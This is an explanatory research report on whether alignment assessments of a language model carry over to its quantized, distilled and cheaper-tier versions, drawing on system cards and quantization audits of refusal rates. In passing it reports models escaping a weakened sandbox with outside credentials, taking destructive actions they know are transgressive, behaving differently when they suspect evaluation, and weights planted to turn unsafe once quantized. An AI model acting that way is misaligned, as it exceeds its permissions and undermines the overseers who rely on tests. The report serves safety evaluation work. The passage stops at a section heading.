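# Whether an alignment assessment of one model holds for its distilled, smaller and quantized versions

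## What an alignment assessment shows, and how smaller versions of a model are made

An alignment assessment is the set of tests and analyses that an AI developer uses to judge whether a model behaves as intended, and offers as evidence that the model is safe to use. Developers of large language models publish these assessments in system cards, the long technical documents that accompany a release. Each assessment covers one model, but many people instead run a copy of that model stored with less precision so that it fits on a cheaper machine, a smaller model that learned from its outputs, or the less expensive of two models that a company sells side by side. This report loosely calls all three derivatives of the assessed model. Whether the original evidence applies to a derivative depends on what that evidence consists of and how the derivative was made.

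### What the evidence consists of

Most of an alignment assessment consists of behavioural tests, in which testers put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and record what it does. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the company's flagship model of September 2026, covers whether the model keeps to restrictions, heeds warnings and, while working on a hard hacking problem, leaves alone a honeypot (a weakness that testers plant as a temptation). Other tests check whether the model is honest with users in coding work and when a search tool is broken. OpenAI also simulated the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, to forecast misbehaviour there. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, ran their own evaluations. Assessments by Anthropic, the developer of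 the Claude models, also include reports from pilot use, a review of the training data and an automated behavioural audit. In the audit, one model plays through many scenarios with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcripts. The tested model loses marks for misleading users, cooperating with misuse or being uncooperative without good reason.

Some of the evidence comes from the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, which interpretability researchers examine for signs of what the model represents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that the actions are transgressive. Researchers could not tell from the behaviour alone whether the model was aware of this or merely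 clumsy.

Developers also use how a model was made as evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports the claim that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely with four sub-claims, which cite experience with earlier Anthropic models, experience with "adversarially-designed training processes", the specific processes that produced the models in question, and the alignment assessment. The appeal to earlier models is already an inference from one model to another. The appeal to specific training processes applies only to those training runs, so it doesn't support claims about a student model trained in a different run. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

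Behavioural tests can mislead because a model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the November releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict, so it also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability.

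Assessments also face a statistical problem. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that ordinary AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research has to give evidence that a hazardous behaviour is absent, even under untested conditions. If a model passes 1,800 test scenarios without failing, its true failure rate on similar scenarios could, at 95% confidence, still be as high as about 1 in 600, and the tests set no limit on its failure rate in other kinds of scenario. The paper gives the example of a model that scores 99.9% on a benchmark. The few failures matter more than the score, because a safety claim has to rule them out. Derivatives make the problem worse, because the procedure that creates them can leave average performance unchanged and still add failures.

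### How a safety case uses it

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence attached to each claim. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) holds that the argument should cover the system from development through the period after deployment. AI developers have adopted safety cases more recently, and they use the alignment assessment as one piece of evidence for one or more of the claims. Which claims it supports matters a good deal for derivatives of the model.

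The literature contains a hierarchy of argument types, which *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists as inability, control and alignment. An inability argument is that the model cannot do the harm. A control argument is that safeguards around the model would prevent the harm even if it tried. An alignment argument is that the model would not try, even where it could succeed.

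Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an inability argument. It claims that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developer never intended). According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, a working knowledge of its own circumstances. Evaluations on proxy tasks indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro falls short on at least one of these. The reviewers note that this avoids the harder problem of proving alignment directly, because the top-level claim doesn't depend on what Gemini would choose to do if it had both abilities.

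The wording of a safety claim determines which models and situations it covers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the sample claim that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". If true, this would cover every smaller copy, but it is very hard to establish when anyone with the weights can train the copy further. Another sample claim is that safety training enforces refusal "across tested scenarios". This covers only the tested model in those scenarios, and extending it to other models or scenarios requires a further argument.

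### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. The two moved in opposite directions between Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security describes Anthropic's tests of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Yet Mythos 5.2 is better at hacking, the capability relevant to escaping. An engineer at Mozilla, which uses these models to find flaws in Firefox, said it found roughly twice as many as Mythos 5.1.

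However, the rate in a test like this may be low either because the model declines to leave the sandbox or because it is too weak to find the way out. The second explanation is unlikely for a strong model but may be right for a small derivative. In that case, the low rate is evidence of inability, and the tester learns little from it about what the model would do in an easier setting.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily many models use tools they should not, and found general capability "largely decoupled" from this propensity. Under standard tests, OpenAI's o3 misused tools in 2.2% of cases and the smaller o4-mini in 7.8%, but when the testers applied pressure, propensities among such apparently well-behaved models rose as high as 59.3%. A propensity measured under one set of conditions therefore does not automatically hold under another, for the same model or for its derivative.

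### Quantization: rounding the weights

A language model is stored as a long list of weights, which are numbers set during training that the computer combines with the input to work out each next word. Developers usually release the weights at 16 bits each, in FP16 or bf16 format, and that version counts as full precision. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, typically by converting 16-bit floating-point numbers to 4-bit integers (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026, *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*).

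Four bits can represent 16 values. If a small group of weights runs from -0.8 to 0.7, 16 evenly spaced levels have 15 gaps between them, so the step is 1.5 divided by 15, or 0.1. A weight of 0.234 is 2.34 steps above zero, which rounds to 2. The file stores that 2, along with one step size for the whole group, and the program multiplies them when the model runs to get 0.2. The rounding error is -0.034, and no weight in the group can change by more than half a step, or 0.05. With 8 bits, there would be 256 levels about 0.006 apart, and the same weight would become 0.235. An outlier makes the rounding less precise for the whole group. For example, adding a single weight of 3.0 would increase the 4-bit step to about 0.25.

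Quantization saves memory. Seventy billion weights take up 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each, and 35 GB at 4 bits, plus a little for the step sizes.

The names GGUF, GPTQ and AWQ are common on sites where people download quantized models. GGUF is a file format from llama.cpp, a project for running models on ordinary computers, and it stores the weights together with the model's vocabulary and settings. A GGUF file can hold weights rounded in many different ways, with labels such as Q8_0 (8 bits) or Q4_K_M (a mixture averaging a little over 4 bits). The basic schemes round the weights block by block without using any sample text. GPTQ and AWQ are rounding methods, chiefly for graphics processors, and both begin by running sample text, called calibration data, through the model. After GPTQ rounds some of a layer's weights, it adjusts the ones it has not yet rounded to offset the error in the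 layer's output. AWQ finds the channels where activations are large, because rounding errors there do the most damage. It scales up the weights in those channels before rounding and scales down the matching inputs by the same factor, which leaves their product unchanged and shrinks the error.

Two 4-bit builds (stored copies) of the same model can therefore contain different numbers. Static methods fix their scaling factors beforehand, and dynamic methods compute them as the model runs. GPTQ and AWQ are both designed to keep the layers' outputs close to the original on the calibration text. If that text is ordinary prose, nothing in the procedure gives priority to cases where the model should refuse. Al Hakim and colleagues suggest that compression may disproportionately affect the weights that filter harmful content. They propose scoring the weights by how much they matter for safety and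 fairness relative to general ability, and keeping the top-scoring ones at 16 bits.

### Distillation: training a student on a teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and has its own weights. It learns to imitate the teacher on a set of texts called the transfer corpus. For example, *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) studies students of 120 to 760 million weights whose teacher was the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

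In the simplest variant, the transfer corpus is the teacher's answers to a large number of prompts. The student trains on these answers as it would on any other text, learning to give each next token (a word or a piece of one) a higher probability. This requires only the ability to send the teacher prompts, so people other than the developer can do it. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for training another model on Claude's outputs without authorisation.

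A developer who has the teacher's probabilities can pass on more. At every position in a text the teacher assigns a probability T(v) to each token v in the vocabulary, and the student assigns its own, S(v). Training then minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, averaged over all positions in the corpus:

KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(v) · log( T(v) / S(v) ), summed over every token v

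The loss is zero where the teacher and student assign the same probabilities. Suppose the teacher begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with probability 0.1, while the student's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The loss at that position is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 with natural logarithms, and training makes the student more likely to refuse. If the student learned from a single written answer by the teacher instead, it would see only one word at this position and not how likely the teacher was to choose the other.

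In both variants the student trains on text that it did not write. In use it continues its own text, so a small early mistake can lead to text unlike any of the teacher's samples. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the training text. The teacher scores each token by the probability it assigns to it, and training moves the student towards tokens that the teacher considers more probable. Developers often reverse the divergence to KL(S ‖ T), which heavily penalises the student for writing things that the teacher would almost never write.

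None of these losses has a term for situations absent from training. Shubham and colleagues give this as one reason a student can match its teacher on perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and still differ from it in truthfulness or ethics. The transfer corpus captures only part of the teacher's behaviour, and rare or context-dependent behaviour gets less supervision than the dominant patterns. A small student's limited capacity may increase this bias toward the dominant patterns. Outsiders can seldom check this, because the corpus is often unavailable after a distilled model is released.

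### Lighter tiers, and what each derivative shares

A lighter tier is a smaller or cheaper model that a developer sells beside a larger one. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. The label is commercial, and a company could make such a model by distillation, by separate training on similar data, or by some mixture. Shubham and colleagues note that developers may not fully disclose how they made their models.

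The three kinds of derivative differ in how much they share with the tested model. A quantized build has the tested model's own weights, each changed slightly at most. A student has none of those weights, unless the developer started it from a copy, and is linked to the teacher only by training on its outputs for the prompts in the corpus. A lighter tier may have neither the weights nor any training on the outputs, and may share only a brand, a release date and perhaps a training recipe. Some safeguards also sit outside the weights. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 run on one underlying model, and Fable's stricter limits come from classifiers, separate filters that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology. A copy of the weights alone would not include those filters, and neither would a student.

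Lighter tiers of a model tend to come with their own tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, discusses OpenAI's system card for the two models, in which both score much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But quantized and distilled versions often come from third parties, and a reader who wants to rely on the developer's assessment then has to infer how the new version behaves from tests of the original model.

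### From the tested model to the derivative

Write M for the tested model and M' for the derivative. The reasoning has four steps.

1. Tests support a claim about M, for example that it refuses nearly all harmful requests.
2. M' comes from M by a certain procedure.
3. The procedure preserves the property that the claim describes.
4. So the claim holds of M'.

The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true. The first has all the uncertainty of the original assessment. The second is easy to establish for a quantized build and harder for a student, and it may be false for a lighter tier. Experiments can test the third by giving M and M' the same prompts and comparing the results.

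A claim that a procedure preserves a model's behavior must also name the property preserved and state the most it can change. For example, if model M refuses 98% of harmful requests and the procedure lowers that share by at most two percentage points, the resulting model M' refuses at least 96%. A procedure can preserve one property without preserving another. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 ordinary questions and 100 harmful requests, and quantization changes 30 answers, all from refusing a harmful request to complying with it. The quantized model differs from the original on only about 0.3% of the set, but its refusal rate on harmful requests is 30 percentage points lower.

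One argument bypasses the third step. It holds that danger depends on capability, and that a smaller or coarser version of a model can do no more than the original, and usually less. On this view, if the original was safe enough to release, the weaker version must be too, even if its other properties have changed. Anthropic reasons partly this way in the system card for Claude Opus 5, noting that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had already judged very low. Anthropic also reports Opus 5's own results, including its best scores to date on the automated behavioural audit.

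The argument works well when the original model was judged safe because it lacked a dangerous ability, since a model without expert-level stealth is unlikely to gain it when its weights are rounded. If the original was judged safe because of its propensities, the argument also has to assume that the weaker model is no more inclined to misbehave than the stronger one. Test results for cheaper models sold alongside larger ones are direct evidence about that assumption.

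## Quantized builds that kept their answer quality but refused fewer harmful requests

People who publish or install quantized builds usually check that they still answer ordinary questions well, but a good score doesn't show that the developer's safety results still hold. In tests on small open models, Kadadekar (2026), *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found nine builds that scored about as well as the original or better on quality, while their refusal rate (the share of harmful requests that a model declines) fell by 12 to 68 percentage points.

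### How the audit worked

Kadadekar, an independent researcher, used 51 builds of six models: Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion weights), Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion), Mistral 7B, and Phi-2 (2.7 billion). Forty are GGUF builds. The four smaller models each have GGUF builds at FP16, Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M, Q4_K_M, Q3_K_S and Q2_K. The two models with 7 billion weights have all of these except FP16, according to Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), a project report on the same builds. The other 11 are 4-bit builds, five AWQ and six GPTQ. The baseline for each model is its most precise GGUF build.

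To measure quality, Kadadekar gave each build 735 prompts covering summaries, question answering, code, creative writing, classification and two multiple-choice exams. BERTScore measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer, using a language model's representation of each word. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. A third score measures coherence.

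The safety tests used 468 prompts per build. Some are plain harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, and others wrap such requests in jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get around a refusal. The rest test truthfulness and social bias. A keyword matcher looked for common refusal phrases, and a judge model, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, separately labelled answers as refusing or complying.

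Kadadekar calls a build a hidden danger when its quality falls by no more than 2 points and its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. A build whose quality falls by 2 to 5 points counts as a near case. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B don't qualify because they lost quality and safety together, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

### The nine builds and the near case

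The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | -68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | -61.82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | -13.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | -0.83 | -22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | -20.91 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | -55.45 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | -1.46 | -15.91 |
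| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | -0.26 | -12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | -12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near case) | Q2_K | -2.12 | -11.36 |

Seven of the nine builds that kept their answer quality but refused fewer harmful requests are among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. The other two, and the one that nearly met the same criteria, are GGUF builds at the bottom of the series.

In the most extreme example, the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B refused 68 fewer of every 100 harmful requests than the FP16 version did, while its BERTScore was 8.49 points higher. Its answers probably weren't better, since rounding a model's weights should not improve them. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3* attributes the gain to "degenerate output patterns", with more repetition, and reports that ROUGE-L rose by 27 points for the same reason. The example therefore shows as much about BERTScore as about quantization, and someone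 who read a few dozen of the answers might well have noticed the problem. The builds of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B are less extreme but more worrying, because their BERTScore barely changed while their refusal rates fell by 12 to 23 points.

The GGUF builds at similar precision did much better. By the judge model's labels, no Q4_K_M or Q5_K_M build changed its refusal rate by more than 2.73 points, while the worst AWQ build changed by 56.82 and the worst GPTQ build by 51.36. The losses in the table are larger, apparently because they come from the keyword matcher. On that measure, Chimeraforge reports Q5_K_M within 3.18 points of baseline and, on the models where it compares the formats directly, Q4_K_M within 3 to 10 points. Both measures show a wide gap between formats. Kadadekar still treats Q5_K_M only as a cautious starting point for review, and rejects one of the six Q4_K_M builds.

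The gap may also come from the software used to run the models. The GGUF builds, including the baselines, ran in Ollama, a program based on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in other software. Programs can differ in how they apply the chat template (the markers that show a model where the user's turn starts and stops), and a chat model without its usual template may refuse less. Running the FP16 weights in the same software as the AWQ and GPTQ builds would separate the effect of the software from that of the rounding. Until someone does that, it is not safe to attribute the whole 68 points to GPTQ.

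The refusal counts are also uncertain. The keyword matcher and the judge disagreed by more than 20 points on 23 of the 51 builds, and by 65 points on Mistral's Q4_K_M build. Two AI judges agreed much more closely. When Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers, it matched the first judge on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten builds changed category. But because both judges are AI models, they may make the same mistakes where a human rater would not.

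Kadadekar limits the claim to the sizes tested, which go up to about 7 billion parameters. The prompts are in English, and each conversation has a single turn. One person did the audit, and its tests cover only part of an alignment assessment. They do not measure whether a quantized agent would still keep to its restrictions or avoid exploiting a planted weakness.

### Why a quality score could not stand in for a refusal test

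A developer who finds that a quality score is a good proxy for safety in one model cannot assume it will be in another. Kadadekar's audit paired three quality scores with six safety measures (refusal, truthfulness and bias resistance, each scored by keyword and by judge). It compared them both as raw levels and as changes from baseline, which gives 36 pairings. In all 36, a model's higher-quality builds were also its safer ones for some models but not for others. BERTScore, for example, rose with the refusal rate in three models and fell with it in the other three.

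This is weaker evidence than it sounds that quality and refusal are related in opposite ways in different models. Each correlation rests on nine builds at most. If quality and refusal were unrelated, each model's correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all six models would share a sign only once in 32 times. Chance alone would then produce mixed signs in about 35 of the 36 pairings. The data fit both no relationship and opposite relationships, but in either case a quality score would be useless as a proxy for refusal. Kadadekar also gives more weight to the list of dangerous builds than to the correlations.

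A model can also keep its answer quality but refuse less often when its weights are unchanged. As a model writes, its intermediate results for earlier tokens are stored in a KV cache, and many services round these to save memory. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou measured 11 models of 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity got only 3% worse. The precision at which refusals began to collapse differed by as much as four bits between model families, so they found no setting that was safe for all. A developer's assessment would miss this even if a service ran the exact weights the developer had tested.

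*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) explains why an average can hide the damage. Perplexity depends on all the dimensions of a model's activations, but refusal depends on a few. Let α be the average energy (squared size) of the activations in those few dimensions, divided by the average over all of them. If rounding adds the same amount of noise everywhere, then

signal-to-noise ratio for refusal = α × signal-to-noise ratio overall

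With α at 0.1, the noise is ten times larger relative to the refusal signal than to the activations as a whole. Perplexity could therefore still be acceptable at a precision where the noise obscures the refusal signal.

### The refusal direction barely moved

A chat model's activations differ fairly consistently between harmful and harmless requests. Researchers measure the difference by averaging the activations over many requests of each kind and subtracting one average from the other. The result is a direction in the model's activations, and Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that it largely determines whether a model refuses. Removing this refusal direction makes a model comply far more often. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, used a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified in this way as a deliberately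 unsafe comparison. Human raters judged 59% of its answers safe, compared with 91% for the ordinary model.

Quantization changed this direction only slightly in the AWQ and GPTQ builds Kadadekar tested. Kadadekar compared the direction in each build with the one at FP16, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones in a space of thousands of dimensions. The similarity stayed above 0.97 in every build, an angle of at most about 14 degrees, and was no lower in the dangerous builds than in the others. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), which compares real rounding error with random changes of matched size, notes that Chhabra and Khalili had already found the direction intact after 8-bit and AWQ quantization.

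The cosine doesn't measure how far a request pushes the activations along the refusal direction. Suppose a request pushes them 10 units at FP16, and the model refuses anything above 8. If rounding cuts the push to 7, the model complies even though the cosine is still 1. Kadadekar leaves the size of the push for later work. In the KV cache experiments, rounding error fell 8.2 times more heavily on the refusal direction in one type of model than in another, which would fit this explanation.

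Kadadekar also tried other internal measurements. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the rest, but this was true in both safe and dangerous builds. The uncertainty of the first token didn't separate the two groups either. Quantization can preserve a representation almost perfectly without preserving the behaviour that depends on it, which is a problem for anyone relying on interpretability evidence from a full-precision model.

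The wording of refusals was a better guide than quality scores. Dangerous builds tended to use their stock opening phrase less often and to write longer, more varied refusals. In the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Kadadekar combined four such features into an index that flagged all ten dangerous builds and cleared 23 of the 45 non-baseline builds. But Kadadekar fitted the index to the same builds. Computing it also requires a build's answers to harmful requests, so it saves less work than a quality score would have.

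### Other models, methods and temperatures

Kharinaev and colleagues compared four quantization methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the best method for Llama was the worst for Mistral. They used 1,067 difficult English prompts from the XSafety benchmark. GPT-4o rated how likely a model was to decline each candidate prompt, and people then removed the poor ones. A judge model that agreed with human raters 92% of the time scored the answers. At full precision, 93.06% of Llama's answers were safe. The share was 93.25% with QUIK, a 4-bit method that leaves a few sensitive vectors unrounded. It fell to 89.50% with AWQ and to 84.44% with QUIP#, which replaces groups of weights with entries from a codebook. Mistral started at 84.82% and fell to 83.13% with AWQ, its best method, and to 76.38% with QUIK, its worst.

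Five linguists also rated Llama's answers by hand. They found 7.4% unsafe at full precision, 7.8% with QUIK and 13.5% with 2-bit QUIP#, which also produced gibberish or repeated text in 6.3% of cases.

In the same experiment, ordinary Llama and the version without a refusal direction both scored 73.9 on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice exam about safe behaviour. The second model still picks the safe answer but no longer acts on it, so a developer who checked a quantized build with this exam alone could miss a complete loss of refusal.

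AWQ lowered Mistral 7B's score by less than 2 points here and by almost 16 in Kadadekar's audit. The two studies use different measures, since an answer can be safe without being a refusal, and their prompts and software also differ. The gap is still large for the same format and nearly the same model, so any single figure for AWQ's effect is hard to defend. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) cites a larger version of the study by Kharinaev and colleagues, which documents worse alignment across 66 quantized variants.

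Prasad and Pal (2026) report a more reassuring result in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine chat models at FP16, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, using six temperatures up to 1.0. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable next token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 responses from 161 configurations.

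4-bit AWQ lowered or did not change the attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer) for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature mattered more than quantization. At a temperature of 1.0, a measure of how often a vulnerable model's decision flipped reached 53%, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Quantization and higher temperature did not generally amplify each other's effects. Prasad and Pal conclude that ordinary quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models, and that testers who claim safety at higher temperatures should draw several answers per prompt.

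This doesn't directly contradict the worst of Kadadekar's results, because Prasad and Pal used GPTQ only at 8 bits and Kadadekar used it only at 4. Their AWQ results do conflict, possibly because of the models they chose.

All of these losses were accidental, but Egashira and colleagues showed that someone can deliberately prepare weights that behave well at full precision and badly once a user quantizes them. If the supplier of the weights is untrustworthy, a clean assessment at full precision is weak evidence about the quantized build that people run.

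### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, tested larger and newer models, chiefly Qwen3.6-27B. He measured the average number of bits each build used per weight. The build labelled 4-bit averages 5.2, because parts of the model stay at higher precision. The smallest, at 1.1 bits, comes from a separate low-bit version of the model. He ran refusal and multiple-choice tests, and also used open-ended requests, in eight languages, that leave room for a stereotype without asking for one. In one, a landlord says that some tenants are behind on the rent, and that some of the late payers are students and some are middle-aged.

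| Qwen3.6-27B, share in % | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses direct harmful requests | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Picks the unbiased multiple-choice answer | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Correct on a general knowledge exam | 94.7 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 87.7 |
| Open answers with a stereotype, independent judge | not run | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| Open answers with a stereotype, small Qwen judge | not run | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

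In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026), refusal held at every quantization level, even where general knowledge had started to decline. Yet Claude Sonnet 5, the independent judge, found stereotypes in 24 to 27% of the quantized builds' open-ended answers. Ferrara writes that "whatever changes is attributable to compression alone". The design would justify that claim if it had a baseline, but he did not run the open-ended test on the full-precision model. The original Qwen may produce stereotypes just as often, so the result does not show that quantization made the builds worse. The article also asks evaluators to record the precision they tested.

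Whether heavier compression makes the problem worse depends on which model judges the answers. The small Qwen judge's scores rose steadily with compression, while Claude Sonnet 5's were much higher and roughly flat. In a separate pilot, the two independent judges agreed on 85% of answers, but the Qwen judge's scores did not correlate with either's, so the flat result deserves more trust. Ferrara calls the rise provisional. In a screen of five other model families, no change between the 8-bit and 2-bit builds exceeded the margin of error.

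The best evidence for an effect comes from a second benchmark, CEB, which asks for continuations of text. The independent judge found bias in 13.5% of answers at 5.2 bits and 23.0% at 2.8 bits. With about 960 prompts per build, that difference is more than five standard errors. This suggests that going from moderate to severe compression does some harm, but it doesn't show how the moderate build compares with the original.

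An average score can also stay the same while many individual answers change. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, evaluated 50 quantized models on 13 bias datasets. They found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall score, because as many answers improved as got worse. The switches were concentrated where the model was uncertain.

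Letting Qwen reason before it answered roughly halved its stereotype rate, as measured by the small judge, but the same change had almost no effect on Google's Gemma-4-31B.

### Why one set of models kept refusing

Ferrara's explanation is about margins. Before a model writes a token, it gives every candidate a score. Let m be the amount by which the refusing continuation beats the complying one. Rounding shifts that margin by a random amount whose typical size, σ, doubles with each bit removed, and the chance that the model switches is

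P(switch) = Φ(-m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a margin of 4 and suppose that σ is 1 at 4 bits. The chance of a switch is then about 0.003%. At 3 bits σ is 2 and the chance is 2.3%, and at 2 bits it is 16%. A margin of 1 would already give 16% at 4 bits. Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests, so Ferrara expects wide margins there. They rarely train models not to volunteer a stereotype, so he expects narrow ones.

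He didn't measure the margins, and he says his three data points can't confirm the formula. Razan and Shivam provide some outside support for the idea. They measured first-token margins and found that the refusals that break under 4-bit quantization are the ones that had the smallest margins at full precision. They also found that random noise underpredicts the number of switches, so the formula probably underestimates the effect of real rounding error.

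If this explanation is right, Kadadekar's models refused by narrower margins, which is plausible because they are smaller and older. Among the GPTQ builds in the table, the losses shrink as the models grow, from 68 points at 1 billion weights to 55 at 2.7 billion, 21 at 3 billion and 12 at 7 billion. Prasad and Pal's exception was likewise the weakest model in their set. But a larger size does not guarantee that quantization is safe, since Xu and colleagues found no universally safe precision for the KV cache among models of up to 72 billion weights.

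The formats tested explain part of the difference between the two studies, without any appeal to margins. Ferrara tested GGUF and natively low-bit builds but no AWQ or GPTQ builds. Kadadekar's GGUF builds also kept most of their refusals at about 4 bits, so the two studies agree there. They disagree at the lowest bit widths, where one of Kadadekar's Q2_K builds changed by 16 points on the judge's measure and Ferrara's 2.8-bit build held steady. Differences in model size or training probably explain this, though the refusal prompts also differ.

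The two studies have no model in common, so their results can't separate the effect of the quantization format from the effect of model size. Testing AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen3.6-27B against a full-precision copy, in the same software and on Kadadekar's prompts, would show how much each contributed to the collapse in refusals.

### Quantizing with safety in the objective

Several newer quantization methods aim to preserve or restore safety. *Q-resafe* (2025) patches the quantized build to bring its refusals closer to the original's. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantization step itself to restore safety. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) guides the rounding with a contrastive loss, which rewards staying close to safe behaviour and away from unsafe behaviour.

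Al Hakim and colleagues propose critical weight protection, which leaves the most safety-relevant weights at 16 bits. In a model with 70 billion weights, protecting 1% of them adds about 1 GB to a 35 GB file, plus the space needed to record which weights are protected.

Such repairs are usually judged by whether they lower the attack success rate compared with ordinary quantization, and the size of the gain depends on the test conditions. *Q-resafe* varies the data used during quantization, from ordinary helpful text to openly harmful examples, and in one scenario generates 49 responses to each request under different sampling settings. In its example with Llama 2 7B, lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 turned a refusal into compliance, so testers can't assume that a lower temperature is safer. Al Hakim and colleagues average results over three random seeds on 939 instructions that a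 model should refuse, and test jailbreaks in English, Korean and Arabic. According to Ferrara, they found the worst damage outside English, which an English-only audit such as Kadadekar's would not detect.

A method that scores weights by their effect on refusal will not necessarily preserve other behaviour, such as honesty about a failed search or restraint in a sandbox. The repaired build is also another derivative, with weights that differ from both the developer's model and the plain quantized copy. Kadadekar tested none of these repairs, and argues that anyone who uses one should check it with direct safety tests as well as quality scores.

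## Three small chat models whose 4-bit builds changed in different ways

Kadadekar found 4-bit builds that refused far less often than the originals, while Prasad and Pal found most of theirs no easier to misuse. Ege Kaya of the University of British Columbia suggests a reason for the difference in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (November 2026). Rounding is only one of many ways to change a model's weights by a given amount. If refusal depends on the pattern of the changes and not just their size, two 4-bit builds of the same model can behave differently, and audits of different builds can reach different results.

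Kaya tested three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights: Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, and Llama-3.2-3B from Meta. The main 4-bit builds came from mlx-lm, a program for running language models on Apple computers, which by default divides the weights into groups of 64 and rounds each weight to the nearest level. Kaya pre-registered the study, writing down the main tests and how to interpret them before collecting the data. The plan is in a private repository with dated entries rather than a public registry, so readers have to ask for the history to check the dates.

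### More compliance in one model, less in another

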